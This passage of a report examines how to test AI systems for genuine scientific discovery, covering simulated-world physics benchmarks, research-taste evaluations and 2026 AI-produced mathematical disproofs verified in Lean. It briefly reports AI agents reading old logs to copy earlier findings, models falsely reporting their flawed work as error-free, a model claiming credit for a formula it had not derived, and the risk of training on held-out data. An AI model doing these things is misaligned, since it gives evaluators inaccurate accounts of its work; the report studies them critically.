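The part about bodily experience is weaker. Everyone in 1907 knew how falling feels, but only Einstein drew the conclusion, so the experience isn't sufficient. Zahavy doesn't show that it is necessary either, since a written description of the falling person contains the relevant facts and a system could also run a simulation. He concedes that an AI could spot the clash between Maxwell's constant speed of light and Newton's absolute time, which is the kind of contradiction that led Einstein to special relativity. His argument also implies that the 1911 version of the test is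 easier than he suggests, because the equivalence principle was already in print. A model trained on text up to 1906 would test his claim much better.

Shalyt and colleagues think the missing skill is judgement. They argue that new ideas are easy to produce, but that it is hard to estimate which ones will be worth years of work. Scientists rarely write down how they do this, so models have few examples to learn from. Training also pushes models towards a field's consensus, while revolutionary work looks wrong to those who hold the consensus until the work changes it. As of July 2026, when Shalyt and colleagues wrote, no AI discovery in physics had introduced a successful new principle or mathematical framework.

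### How much a result would tell us

Shalyt and colleagues support historical tests like Hassabis's, along with tests in artificial worlds with hidden laws, and write that "Either outcome would be valuable". A pass would show a path to machines that discover theories. If a system could rediscover old theories but never found new ones, the obstacle might be physics itself, because the remaining theories may be too complicated or too hard to test. We would also learn something about AI from a failure under controlled conditions.

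A failure by one of today's historical models is very weak evidence about whether language models could ever make such discoveries. Suppose a small model has one chance in a thousand of passing honestly if language models are capable of such discoveries, and no chance if they aren't. It will almost certainly fail either way, so a failure lowers the odds that they are capable by only 0.1%. A failure becomes informative when the model is good enough that we had reason to expect a pass. If that one-in-a-thousand chance were one in two, a failure would halve the odds.

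Leakage similarly weakens the evidence from a pass. If the same small model has a 1% chance of passing because something about relativity slipped into its training text, a pass has a probability of about 1.1% if language models can make such discoveries and 1% if they can't. A pass therefore raises the odds that they can by a factor of only 1.1. If the testers cut the risk of a decisive leak to one in 100,000, a pass would multiply those odds by about 100. Leaks can only help a model, so they give no reason to doubt a failure.

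Benrimoh and colleagues accept that a system could fail their test and still develop into a superintelligence, an AI that far exceeds people in every domain. Far less text existed in 1905 than today, and AI systems depend heavily on large amounts of good data, so a system that fails when trained on the older text might make discoveries when trained on modern text. They still expect at least some future superintelligences to pass, because human brains become intelligent on far less text than any language model needs, which suggests that design matters more than the amount of data. That argument applies to a particular machine only if it learns from text about as efficiently as a person does. Hla's model was trained on more text than any physicist of 1900 could have read in a lifetime, but it couldn't answer hard school science questions.

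## Tests scored by experiment instead of accepted theory

The Einstein Test withholds a theory from a model by limiting its training data to material from before a certain date, which excludes the best modern models. Testers can include those models by inventing a world whose laws differ from ours, letting the system observe it or experiment in it, and scoring how well it predicts what happens next. To pass, the system has to reject the textbook theory, which is wrong in that world, so a model trained on every physics textbook may even be at a disadvantage.

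A simulated world can also provide a more reliable answer key. On an ordinary exam, an expert works out each answer and can make a mistake, as many did in the physics benchmarks that Ansari and colleagues reviewed. In a simulated world, the tester can run the program and record what happens. The record is correct for that world even if the tester has misunderstood some consequence of the laws they wrote.

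### Worlds in which Newton is wrong

In *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds*, Dong Zhang (2026) tested Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on three such worlds. In the simplest, force equals mass times velocity (F = mv), not mass times acceleration as in Newton's law (F = ma). If someone pushes a block from rest with a steady force, under Newton's law the block keeps gaining speed, so it goes four times as far in twice the time. Under F = mv it reaches full speed at once, goes only twice as far in twice the time, and stops as soon as the push ends.

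The second world follows Aristotle's physics. Heavier things fall faster, a cart stops when nobody pushes it, and a vacuum is impossible. This theory appeared many times in the models' training data, almost always as an example of a mistake. In the third, called Decay World, everything measurable about a closed system shrinks by 1% a second, including the swing of a pendulum, the heat of a sealed cup and the spin of a top.

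The models got 10 to 12 written observations of each world, in everyday language, and couldn't run experiments. They had to find the rules, restate them precisely enough for someone else to apply, predict what would happen in new situations, and finally review their own work for errors. Each stage took place in a fresh session that received only the text of earlier answers. Zhang banned words such as "acceleration" and "inertia" so the models couldn't fall back on memorised phrases. Each model made five attempts at each world.

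| World | Correct rules | All predictions correct | Passed overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| F = mv | 11 of 15 | 14 of 15 | 6 of 15 |
| Aristotle | 10 of 15 | 9 of 15 | 6 of 15 |
| Decay World | 7 of 15 | 1 of 15 | 0 of 15 |

The low overall pass rates depend heavily on what Zhang required for a pass. In the F = mv world, GPT-5.5 found the right rules and made the right predictions in all five attempts, but failed three because its list of rules was repetitive or badly organised. Gemini had a more serious problem. In four of its five attempts, it brought F = ma back into its rules, although the observations contradicted it. All its predictions were still correct in three of those four, so a test scored on predictions alone would have passed it despite its wrong theory.

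The opposite happened in Decay World, where models that understood the rule often calculated with ordinary physics. In one observation, a weight on a spring swings 10 cm at first and 3.7 cm after 100 seconds, which matches a loss of 1% a second (0.99¹⁰⁰ is about 0.37). On later questions, the most common mistake was to assume that the energy decayed at this rate and calculate the swing from that. A spring's energy is proportional to the square of its swing, so if the energy fell by 1% a second, the swing would fall by only about 0.5% a second and would still be 6.1 cm after 100 seconds. In 60 numerical predictions, the models always got the direction of a change right but got its size wrong 23 times, so a tester who asked only whether the swing would shrink would have missed all of these errors.

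The models also often missed their own mistakes. Across the three worlds, 30 attempts contained an error in the rules or predictions, and in 22 of them the model's review reported none. So when a system rejects a theory and says it has checked its reasoning, evaluators should give that assurance little weight.

Five attempts per model are too few to rank the models, and newer models have since appeared. The marking was also harsh in places. Claude lost credit in the Aristotelian world partly for promising not to import the standard answer about a falling feather, because naming a banned idea counted as using it. The worlds exist only as descriptions, so Zhang had to work out the acceptable answers in advance, as any examiner does. Two language models did the marking, and a person settled their disagreements. That person sided with the Claude judge in 10 of 12 disagreements for the F = mv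 world but only 3 of 17 for the Aristotelian one, so a judge's reliability may vary from world to world.

### The pull of the textbook

Models also give familiar results in place of the ones asked for on exams about real physics. *LLMs Can Tackle High Energy Theoretical Physics, yet Gaps Remain* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 39 models on 75 problems in quantum field theory, the mathematical framework of particle physics. Twelve models scored above 95%. Some failures were what the paper calls strong-prior errors, in which a model uses a familiar textbook result or convention instead of the one the question asks for. These made up 23% of failures among the better half of the models and 13% among the rest. The better models still made fewer of these errors because they failed much less often.

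One question defines a particular transformation of the fields in a theory and asks for the conserved quantity that goes with it. Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, derived the correct expression:

Q/e + θeg/8π².

Here Q and g are electric and magnetic terms that the question defines, e is the strength of the interaction, and θ is a parameter of the theory. The model then multiplied everything by e, because textbooks usually scale the electric charge that way. The question had already fixed the scale, so this step made a correct answer wrong.

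A model can also win marks by deferring to the textbook. Another question asks for a derivation of the central charge, a number that characterises certain quantum theories. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a calculation that gives 2 whatever the value of the theory's parameter λ. It then stated the standard formula, −12λ² + 12λ − 2, and remarked that "many references confirm" its treatment of the signs. The formula is right, so the model got full credit for something it hadn't derived. On average across the models, 7.2% of correct answers came with written reasoning that didn't support them.

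A model that recalls the textbook answer and ignores its own calculations will usually score well on an exam whose key comes from accepted theory, because the textbook is usually right. This habit is also another reason to discount agreement between models, since some of them may have recalled the answer. A test set in a world with altered laws is one of the few where the habit reliably lowers a model's score.

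### Hidden rules and real experiments

*Can an AI Scientist really discover knowledge?* (2026), from the British research funding agency ARIA, describes a test in which the system chooses its own experiments. Albert, a team of language-model agents, works in five simulated worlds that cover chemistry, ecology, genetics, physics and cause and effect. Each world has three to six instruments and about five hidden rules, which ARIA keeps secret so that they don't end up in training data. One agent explores, then another proposes hypotheses, a third chooses which to test and a fourth runs the experiment. They repeat this cycle until the third agent judges the theory complete or 24 hours have passed.

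With GPT-5.5, Albert found all five rules in the chemistry world and all but one in the cause-and-effect world. Gemini 3.5 Flash found every rule in the cause-and-effect world but only two in the chemistry world. In ecology, genetics and physics, neither found more than three of the five rules, and there were some rules that no model found. ARIA tested only Gemini and GPT models. Scores had risen a lot over the previous six months.

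The agents also looked for easier sources of information than experiments. In early runs they could see old logs and shared folders, and some tried to read about previous attempts. ARIA calls this "not irrational", since old logs are useful evidence. But an agent that copies a rule from a log looks just like one that discovered it, so ARIA now isolates each run.

The scoring is generous. ARIA runs each model three times in each world and keeps the best result. A system that finds each of five rules half the time, independently, would average 2.5 rules a run, but the best of its three runs would average 3.4. ARIA also doesn't penalize wrong rules, so a system can submit a long list of guesses without lowering its score. The simulator supplies the experimental results, but the score is the number of the designers' rules that Gemini and GPT models judge the system to have found. A system that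 noticed a real regularity the designers had overlooked would get no credit for it, though it could if ARIA scored predictions instead.

Ordinary science is wrong in all of Zhang's worlds and ARIA's, so a system that rejected every textbook theory on principle would have a head start. Testers could correct for this by mixing in worlds that follow our laws, without telling the system which are which. Suppose a system rejects the standard theory in 95% of the altered worlds but also in 80% of the ordinary ones. Its rejection then multiplies the odds that the theory is wrong by only 0.95/0.80, or about 1.2. If it rejects the theory in just 5% of ordinary worlds, the factor is 19. That skill is useful to measure, but it wouldn't overturn general relativity. A factor of 19 would raise the illustrative one-in-a-million chance that the theory is wrong to 19 in a million, and only if the system is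 as reliable about real gravity as it is about simulated worlds.

### Good predictions without good explanations

*EurekaBench* (Geng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses simulators of real science, with no altered laws. It contains 26 partly solved problems, chosen with scientists, in six fields, from the nervous systems of worms to the flow of Antarctic ice. An agent gets some puzzling observations, a simulator to experiment with and four hours on one powerful processor. It must submit a mechanism that explains the observations and a program that makes predictions from it.

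Geng and colleagues run that program on data the agent hasn't seen. Separately, two language models answer 306 yes-or-no questions about whether the mechanisms yield particular insights, such as why ice deforms differently when squeezed than when stretched. The human figures are for the best mechanisms scientists have found so far.

| | Predictive accuracy | Insights | Problems with a failed constraint |
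|---|---|---|---|
| Human scientists | 48.8% | 69.7% | 0 of 26 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 47.4% | 42.4% | 15 of 26 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 47.4% | 29.4% | 10 of 26 |

In these averages, the best two agents fall just short of human scientists at prediction, although the paper's abstract describes the agents as surpassing them. The gap in insight is much larger. Experts who read the agents' records found that the agents often adjusted a model until it fitted the data and then presented the fit as an explanation. In a problem about how worms search for food, for example, an agent tuned the strengths of connections between neurons to match a target response. In one about a fusion reactor, Fable suspected that a result came from the numerical method but didn't run the simple test that would have settled it.

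However, the insight score depends more on human opinion than the prediction score does. The questions come partly from what human scientists have already found, which favours the human mechanisms, and an agent gets no marks for explaining something nobody thought to ask about. When Geng and colleagues showed Fable the questions in advance on two problems, its insight marks rose sharply, so some of the original gap may be due to Fable not knowing what the examiners wanted. But the experts thought some of the automatic marks were too generous. A fusion scientist judged Fable's best work in the field closer to a master's student's than a researcher's.

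The constraints in the last column are a bigger problem for a system that disagrees with its testers. They are basic assumptions of each field, and a mechanism that breaks one gets an overall score of zero, however well it predicts. This is a sensible way to throw out nonsense, but a list from 1904 would surely have included absolute time, and the rule would have given special relativity a zero. It would be safer to report the broken constraint next to the prediction score.

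### Scoring research decisions by their results

The same approach works for judging research in progress, when there is no finished theory to compare it with. A test can score a researcher's choice of experiments by whether reviewers like it or by what the experiments yield. Anthropic's TASTE uses reviewers' preferences. It has 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals, and the correct answer for each pair is the proposal that experienced researchers preferred. Anthropic estimates that human researchers agree with these labels 77% of the time. A system would lose a mark if it chose the other proposal, even if that proposal was better.

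*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) takes the second route. It contains eight open-ended problems in AI research, such as choosing the data to train a model on. The system under test designs experiments and interprets the results, while a separate coding agent, the same for every system, writes and runs the programs. Each attempt may use up to 40 hours on one processor. The final score is the solution's performance on data the system under test never sees.

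To compare a system with people, Jaffe and Sherburn divide the computing time an expert needed to reach a given score by the time the system needed. If the expert took 40 hours and the system reached the same score in 20, the system gets a multiplier of 2. They recruited 24 experts, at least two for each problem, and used the best human attempt on each as the standard. Claude Opus 5.5 had an average multiplier of 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. The average covers seven problems because the model refused the eighth.

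Suppose a system proposes to discard nine tenths of the training data using a rule that every expert considers absurd. A panel of reviewers would mark the plan down. In *TasteVal*, the coding agent runs the plan as long as it obeys the rules of the task. If the solution scores higher, the system gets the credit, even if nobody understands why the plan worked or admits to having been wrong about it.

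So far, the systems have produced little unorthodox work for this kind of scoring to reward. Jaffe and Sherburn had a language model sort 540 of the systems' submissions by novelty. None contained a component new to the scientific literature, and neither did about 1,600 further experiments from the best runs or the human experts' submissions. Most good solutions, from both people and machines, combined known methods.

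Results can also mislead, because a training run that goes well by luck looks the same as one that goes well thanks to a good idea. The strongest human researchers measured how much results varied between identical runs and ignored any improvement smaller than that, but Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated a run. A system can also raise its score by cheating, for example by training on the data reserved for checking its progress. Jaffe and Sherburn had to audit every run for cheating, but found none in the final submissions of the newest models.

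The tester's choice of measure also matters. The best systems have doubled their advantage every three months since December 2025 when it is measured by computing time, but the doubling time is 14.6 months when the same runs are measured by the quality of the final solution. The scoring rule is usually hidden in real research, and when Jaffe and Sherburn hid it on four of the problems, the multiplier of Claude Opus 5.0 fell from 1.12 to 0.54. The drop could be chance with only four problems, but it suggests that some of the skill lies in working towards a clear target.

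*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes the same difficulty at METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. METR measures a model by its time horizon, which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes in half of its attempts. Time horizons are still growing exponentially on tasks with checkable answers, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), and METR has added tasks that should take people far longer than its original ones. Longer tasks make the measurement more expensive because METR bases a task's difficulty on how long human testers take to finish it.

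Tasks without checkable answers are even harder to score. Newsroom America reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff didn't consider any of them useful. The staff may well be right, but their opinion is again the standard for a correct answer, so they would also have rejected a good test whose merits they didn't see. Someone could check their judgment by running the rejected tests and seeing whether the results predict how models behave, but that would take far longer than reading the tests.

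### Compression as an answer key

A team led by Hector Zenil designed a test, SuperARC, to avoid any reliance on human opinion. It gives a system sequences and asks for short computer programs that reproduce them and predict how they continue. King's College London's *New study introduces a test for artificial superintelligence* (2025) explains that the team defines intelligence by this ability to compress sequences into short programs, and that the team proves compression and prediction are mathematically equivalent.

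For example, a program can produce 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 by printing the five numbers, but then it doesn't predict a sixth. A program that starts at 1 and keeps doubling also produces them, stays the same length however long the sequence gets, and predicts 32. The underlying theory makes this precise by giving a sequence a probability of roughly 2⁻ᴸ, where L is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it. If one continuation needs a program ten bits longer than another does, it is about a thousand times less probable.

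This kind of key is useful for judging a system that knows more than its testers. No general method can find the shortest program for every sequence, so the testers' own best program may not be the shortest. But if a system finds a shorter one, anyone can run it, check the output and count the bits, so the testers have to accept it whatever they believed before.

Compression can also distinguish between theories that make identical predictions. For example, the fully adjusted version of Lorentz's theory makes the same predictions as Einstein's, but its description is longer because it includes the ether.

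Zenil's team tested versions of GPT, DeepSeek, Qwen, Grok, Claude, Gemini and Meta's models. The models mostly did no better than writing programs that print the sequence, and newer versions sometimes did worse than older ones. The team saw no clear progress towards superintelligence. These models date from early 2025 and are far behind today's, so the result is little evidence about current systems. The team also argues for a rival approach that combines machine learning with symbolic programs, and by Goldman's standards that interest is a reason to want an independent repeat of the test.

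Preferring the shortest program is still a choice, even if it isn't an opinion about any particular answer. If you mark points on a circle and join every pair with a straight line, with no three lines crossing at the same point inside, the circle has 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 regions for one to five points, but 31 for six. Someone who recognised where the numbers came from would be right to answer 31, but a test based on the simplest rule, doubling, would mark that answer wrong. For short sequences, the choice of programming language can also change which rule counts as simplest.

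### When the deciding experiment takes years

In the F = mv world, one rough measurement is enough to reject Newton, because the two theories soon disagree by a factor of two. A rival to general relativity that agrees with every past measurement will differ from it by much less than current instruments can detect. If a single measurement has a random error σ and the two theories' predictions differ by d, averaging n measurements shrinks the error to σ/√n. Physicists usually want the difference to be at least five times the error, which requires

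n = (5σ/d)².

Experimenters need seven measurements if the difference between the two theories' predictions is twice the error of one measurement, and 25 million if it is a thousandth of that error. Averaging also cannot remove a fault that affects every measurement in the same way, so in practice someone has to build a better instrument. Einstein predicted gravitational waves in 1916, but no detector recorded one until 2015.

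## Machine proofs that contradicted what experts expected

To settle a disagreement, mathematicians need a proof or a counterexample rather than a better instrument. It makes no difference who finds the result or how unlikely it seemed beforehand. In 2026, AI models answered several famous open questions this way, and many experts had thought some of those answers were false.

### Four results and what people had believed

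Multiplying two matrices (tables of numbers) by the schoolbook method takes about n³ steps if each has n rows and n columns. In 1969, Volker Strassen found a way to multiply 2 × 2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight. Applying his method repeatedly to smaller and smaller blocks of a large matrix reduces the number of steps to about n^2.81, since log₂ 7 is about 2.81. The exponent of matrix multiplication is the lowest power of n that any method can approach. It can't be below 2, because the answer alone has n² entries. By 2024, researchers had reached about 2.371 (Maier, 2026, *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*). According to IFLScience, most experts thought the exponent was 2. Their reasons were partly aesthetic. *Matrix Multiplication Inches Closer to Mythic Goal* (Quanta Magazine, 2021) attributes opinions on the question to "a sense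 of how the world should be".

On 24 November 2026, OpenAI released an AI-generated proof that the exponent of matrix multiplication is exactly 9/4. Ignoring constant factors, multiplying two matrices with 10,000 rows each would then take about a billion steps, compared with 100 million if the exponent were 2 and a trillion with the schoolbook method.

OpenAI had published the faster method in October. Rafael Pass then gave an independent proof of it, other mathematicians extended it to more number systems, and Shpilka (2026) rewrote it for specialists in *Exposition of OpenAI's Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)*. The November paper proves that no method can do better. It shows that a better method would let people compress a certain kind of network repeatedly, past a limit that companion papers establish. OpenAI also had the value of the exponent verified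 in the proof checker Lean.

The unit distance problem asks how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. Paul Erdős, who posed it in 1946, started from a square grid. Each point well inside the grid has four others at distance 1 but 12 at distance 5, because a point 3 steps away in one direction and 4 in the other is also at distance 5 (3² + 4² = 5²). If you shrink the grid to a fifth of its size, those 12 are at distance 1. If you choose the best distance for each size of grid, the number of pairs grows slightly faster than n, but more slowly than n^1.01 or n to any other fixed power above 1. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could do essentially better.

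In *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026), nine mathematicians discuss the AI proof that the conjecture is false. They write that "perhaps most experts believed the conjecture". One of them, W. T. Gowers, had thought about the problem a little but never considered trying to disprove it.

An internal OpenAI model produced the disproof in one attempt, and people then improved the write-up with another AI tool. The proof replaces the whole numbers behind Erdős's grid with a sequence of increasingly complicated number systems. OpenAI asked specialists to check the argument, and the nine mathematicians published a shorter and more general version. One of them, Will Sawin, saw that one prime number was enough where the model had used many.

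Their version proves only that the exponent can exceed 1 by about 6 × 10⁻³⁸. *An incomplete attack on the upper bound of the unit distance problem* (Senger, 2026) reports that Sawin later raised the exponent to 1.014114, while the best upper limit is still 4/3. Even with Sawin's exponent, a million times as many points would give each point only about 22% more neighbours at distance 1, which is too small an increase to notice by drawing examples.

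The Jacobian conjecture is about maps built from polynomials, such as the map sending (x, y) to (x + y², y). The polynomial map sending (x, y) to (x − y², y) undoes it. The Jacobian determinant of a map measures how much it stretches or shrinks a tiny region around each point. Where the determinant is zero, the map flattens the region in at least one direction. The conjecture says that if the determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere, then some polynomial map undoes the original.

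In July 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced on social media a three-dimensional counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture. He had found it with the model Claude Fable 5, after Akhil Mathew prompted the question. Monash Lens' *'hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx'* quotes the announcement in its title. It is less clear what most mathematicians had expected. Quantum Calculus' *Jacobian conjecture solution* is by someone who had set a homework problem on the conjecture and called it beautiful, which doesn't necessarily mean they believed it.

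Opinion was split on the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, which concerns how many edges you may have to walk along to get from one corner of a polytope to another. A polytope is a flat-sided shape in any number of dimensions. In 1957, Warren Hirsch proposed that you never need more edges than the number of faces minus the number of dimensions. A cube, for example, has six faces and three dimensions, and its opposite corners are 6 − 3 = 3 edges apart. Francisco Santos disproved Hirsch's proposal in 2010 with a shape that needs 5% more. The polynomial version allows much longer walks, provided that some fixed polynomial in the numbers of faces and dimensions limits their length.

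OpenAI released a disproof of that version too on 24 November. Kalai (2026), in *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News*, recalls leading an online collaboration in 2010 that tried to prove or disprove the conjecture. Huiberts writes in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* that some researchers had expected it to be true and others false, and most would not have bet either way. The result therefore surprised some experts but didn't overturn a consensus. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI's AI Disproves the Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture in a 57-Page Preprint*, notes that OpenAI hasn't disclosed how much its researchers steered the model.

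### How a 2025 quiz would have marked them

Suppose someone had written a true-or-false quiz in 2025 and taken the answer key from expert opinion.

| Statement | Opinion before 2026 | Likely answer key | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| The exponent of matrix multiplication is 2 | Most experts expected this | True | False |
| Erdős's unit distance conjecture holds | Most experts probably believed it | True | False |
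| The Jacobian conjecture holds in every dimension | Unclear | True, if the writer trusted the conjecture | False |
| The polynomial Hirsch conjecture holds | Divided | None | False |

A system that knew all four correct answers would have scored zero, while one that repeated expert opinion would have got full marks on every question that had an answer key.

These questions would have made a bad quiz, because everyone knew in 2025 that they were open. Experts' guesses about an unproved conjecture are much less reliable than an accepted theory such as general relativity. If experts are wrong about one such conjecture in ten and a system disagrees with them, the formula from the beginning of this report puts the chance that the experts are wrong at 14% for a system that is right 60% of the time on these questions, and at 92% for one that is right 99% of the time. But nobody in 2025 could have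 measured a system's accuracy on questions without known answers, so an answer of "false" without a proof would have deserved little weight, whereas a checked proof settles the question regardless of the system's accuracy.

This section includes these four cases because their answers were surprising, so they don't show how often experts guess wrong. On the day OpenAI disproved the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, it also released a proof of another conjecture that one of Kalai's projects had worked on, about families of sets known as sunflowers.

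A 2025 answer key would have correctly listed all four as "open", but that entry was out of date within a year or so. In *Locally everywhere does not imply everywhere*, Cook (2026) describes asking Claude shortly after Alpöge's announcement whether most mathematicians had believed the Jacobian conjecture. Claude replied that the premise wasn't quite right, since nobody had found a counterexample. If testers had used that model as a grader without showing it the evidence, it would probably have rejected a correct answer that another version of Claude had helped to find.

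### Checking the Jacobian counterexample by hand

The evidence in this case is short enough to print. Write u for 1 + xy. The map sends the point (x, y, z) to three outputs:

first: u³z + y²u(3u + 1)

second: y + 3xu²z + 3xy²(3u + 1)

third: 2x − 3x²y − x³z.

A reader with a pencil can confirm that two different points have the same image. At (0, 0, −1/4), u is 1 and the outputs are −1/4, 0 and 0. At (1, −3/2, 13/2), both u and 3u + 1 equal −1/2, so the outputs are

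first: −13/16 + 9/16 = −1/4

second: −3/2 + 39/8 − 27/8 = 0

third: 2 + 9/2 − 13/2 = 0.

This map has no inverse because it sends three different points, including (−1, 3/2, 13/2), to the same output, (−1/4, 0, 0), so the output doesn't determine the starting point.

It remains to check the determinant, which we calculate from the rate at which each output changes as x, y or z changes. Where x = 0, those nine rates are simple:

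| | As x changes | As y changes | As z changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| First output | 3yz + 7y³ | 8y | 1 |
| Second output | 3z + 12y² | 1 | 0 |
| Third output | 2 | 0 | 0 |

A determinant adds up products of three entries, one from each row and each column, and half of these products get a minus sign. Here the only nonzero product is 1 × 1 × 2, which gets a minus sign, so the determinant is −2. For other values of x the entries are longer, but all the terms except −2 still cancel. The Quantum Calculus post gives a few lines of code that verify this.

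Finding the map was far harder. In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), the mathematician Terence Tao estimates how hard a blind search would be. The map has degree seven, so its determinant could have had terms of up to degree 18. A polynomial of that degree in three variables has 1,330 coefficients, and all but the constant term must be zero, which gives 1,329 conditions (the post has 1,299, a slip that doesn't affect the argument). Each of the map's three outputs has only 120 coefficients to adjust. Tao concludes that brute force was very unlikely to find such a map.

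Tao also explains where the three points come from. Multiplying a linear polynomial by a quadratic one gives a cubic, and a typical cubic is a product of three linear factors. Any of the three could be the original linear polynomial, so three different pairs give the same cubic. The counterexample is a carefully chosen slice of this multiplication. Nobody needed this explanation to accept that the conjecture was false. The map and its points are a witness, the kind of evidence that also lets a judge settle a dispute between two systems without trusting either. The conjecture was still open in two dimensions when Tao wrote.

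The unit distance proof was also much harder to find than to check, though checking it took a specialist. Daniel Litt, who knew the relevant number theory, writes that it didn't take long to be convinced. Thomas Bloom lists what a human would have needed to find it: a lot of time for the problem, a serious wish to disprove something Erdős believed, faith that other number systems were worth exploring, and knowledge of an advanced branch of number theory. The obvious way to generalise Erdős's grid would have discouraged such a person from trying other number systems, because Sawin shows that switching to another system and keeping it fixed gives exactly Erdős's old bound. The model spent most of its written reasoning trying to build a counterexample.

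Gowers proposes measuring how hard a proof is to find by the shortest set of hints an expert would need to reconstruct it. The first hint here would be "look for a counterexample". If a proof and a counterexample had seemed equally likely, that hint would contain one bit of information. If experts gave a counterexample a 5% chance (my figure), it would contain −log₂ 0.05, or about 4.3 bits. By this measure, the experts' confidence made the answer harder for them to find without making the finished proof harder to check.

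Melanie Matchett Wood, another of the nine, warns that people looking at this success don't see all the times AI has claimed a proof and been wrong. She expects that in many cases it will be easier for AI to convince people it has a proof than to produce a correct one. Victor Wang adds that the checking went smoothly partly because the shortened argument is only a few pages long, and that people may be less willing to check the details of a longer one.

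### What a proof checker guarantees

The matrix multiplication paper that rules out better methods is 111 pages long and relies on other new papers. Few people can read such a proof quickly, and a single bad step could invalidate it. A proof checker removes most of this work by confirming that each step of a formal proof follows from the axioms, definitions and earlier results by fixed rules of logic. A small core program does the final checking and applies the same rules whether a person or a machine wrote the proof.

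If the checker accepts a complete proof, the formal statement follows from the axioms, unless the checker's core program has a bug. Testers can reduce that risk by using a second checker. For the Jacobian counterexample, several Lean versions appeared on the day of the announcement. *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz, 2026) separately verified the map in a different system, Isabelle/HOL.

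Some formal proofs assume earlier theorems without proving them, so their conclusions are guaranteed only if those theorems are true. *Beyond the Library* (2026) describes a formal version of the unit distance disproof with 14,831 lines of Lean. The proof assumes two older results from number theory, and the researchers compared their wording of both with the original sources by hand. A separate formal proof of about 33,000 lines assumes the same two results, so it wouldn't expose a mistake in either.

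A proof checker doesn't check whether a formal statement matches what people meant. For example, Lean's natural numbers have no negatives, so Lean defines 2 − 3 as 0. A careless user might write the school rule (a − b) + b = a for natural numbers and ask a system whether it always holds. The system could prove that it doesn't, since (2 − 3) + 3 equals 3 in Lean, not 2, and the checker would accept the proof. The proof is correct, but it doesn't show that the rule fails in ordinary arithmetic. If an AI produces a verified refutation of an accepted claim, testers should read the formal statement and its definitions before they change the answer key.

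For matrix multiplication, the formal statement differs slightly from the paper's theorem. OpenAI packaged the formal statement for Comparator, a tool that checks whether a proof establishes exactly a given statement from Lean's three standard axioms. Maier read the file and found that it allows addition, subtraction and multiplication but not division, which the paper's theorem allows. This hardly matters for the exponent, because Strassen showed in 1973 that over infinite number systems a method can avoid division and keep the same exponent. The paper also proves that any method needs at least n^(9/4)/2 multiplications or divisions for every n ≥ 2, but the formal check doesn't cover that exact figure.

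People can compare two statements like these far faster than they can read 111 pages, but somebody still has to make the comparison. OpenAI published a large collection of results in October (*Sharing AI progress in mathematics*). A few days later, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) reviewed the 372 results in *On mass-produced math*. They found that 42% had complete Lean proofs, but at that point nobody had confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. OpenAI had already withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others. Maier reports that the three withdrawn papers had no formal proof and contained a sign error. OpenAI had warned that "some of the unformalized results could have issues" (quoted in Fortnow, 2026, *OpenAI Math Collection*).

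Huiberts accepted the Hirsch disproof without reading the proof, because it has a Lean certificate. This is a sensible division of work, with the machine checking the steps and the expert thinking about what the statement means. The conjecture matters because of the simplex method, a standard way to solve planning problems, which in theory walks from corner to corner of a polytope. If some walks must be extremely long, that version of the method can't always be fast. But real programs work somewhat differently. For instance, they slightly alter the limits in the problem, and Huiberts and others had already proved that a version that does this runs in polynomial time. Huiberts also mentions an AI's estimate that the smallest polytope in the construction has 10^(10^19) dimensions. So the proof settles the conjecture but changes little for anyone who uses the simplex method.

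### A rule of particle physics that needed a condition

A proof can correct a mistaken derivation in physics, just as it can correct a mistaken mathematical conjecture. Gluons are the particles that carry the strong force, which holds atomic nuclei together. To predict what happens when gluons collide, physicists calculate an amplitude for each possible outcome, a number that determines its probability. They label a gluon plus if its spin points along its motion and minus if its spin points against it. According to the standard argument, if there are more than three gluons and exactly one is minus, the amplitude is zero at tree level (the simplest approximation).

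The argument relies on counting. Each of the n gluons contributes a vector that describes its polarization, and every term in the amplitude multiplies these vectors in pairs, either with each other or with the particles' momenta. Physicists can choose a reference direction without affecting the final answer. With only one minus gluon, they can choose it so that the product of any two polarization vectors is zero. A term can then be nonzero only if every polarization vector is paired with a momentum, but each term contains at most n − 2 momenta. With four gluons, for example, there are four polarization vectors and at most two momenta. Every term therefore contains a product of two polarization vectors, which is zero, so the amplitude vanishes.

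Guevara, Lupsasca and colleagues (2026), in *Single-minus gluon tree amplitudes are nonzero*, point out a gap in the argument. Each gluon's momentum is a product of two simpler objects called spinors. Gluons are "half-collinear" if all their first spinors are parallel, whether or not their second ones are. The formula for each plus gluon's polarization divides by a quantity that depends on the reference direction. If the gluons are half-collinear, the reference direction the argument needs makes this quantity zero, so the argument would require dividing by zero. In this case the amplitude can be nonzero.

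Half-collinear gluons require complex-valued momenta or Klein space, a mathematical setting with two dimensions of time and two of space, so no collider can produce them. Physicists often calculate in such settings because the formulas are simpler.

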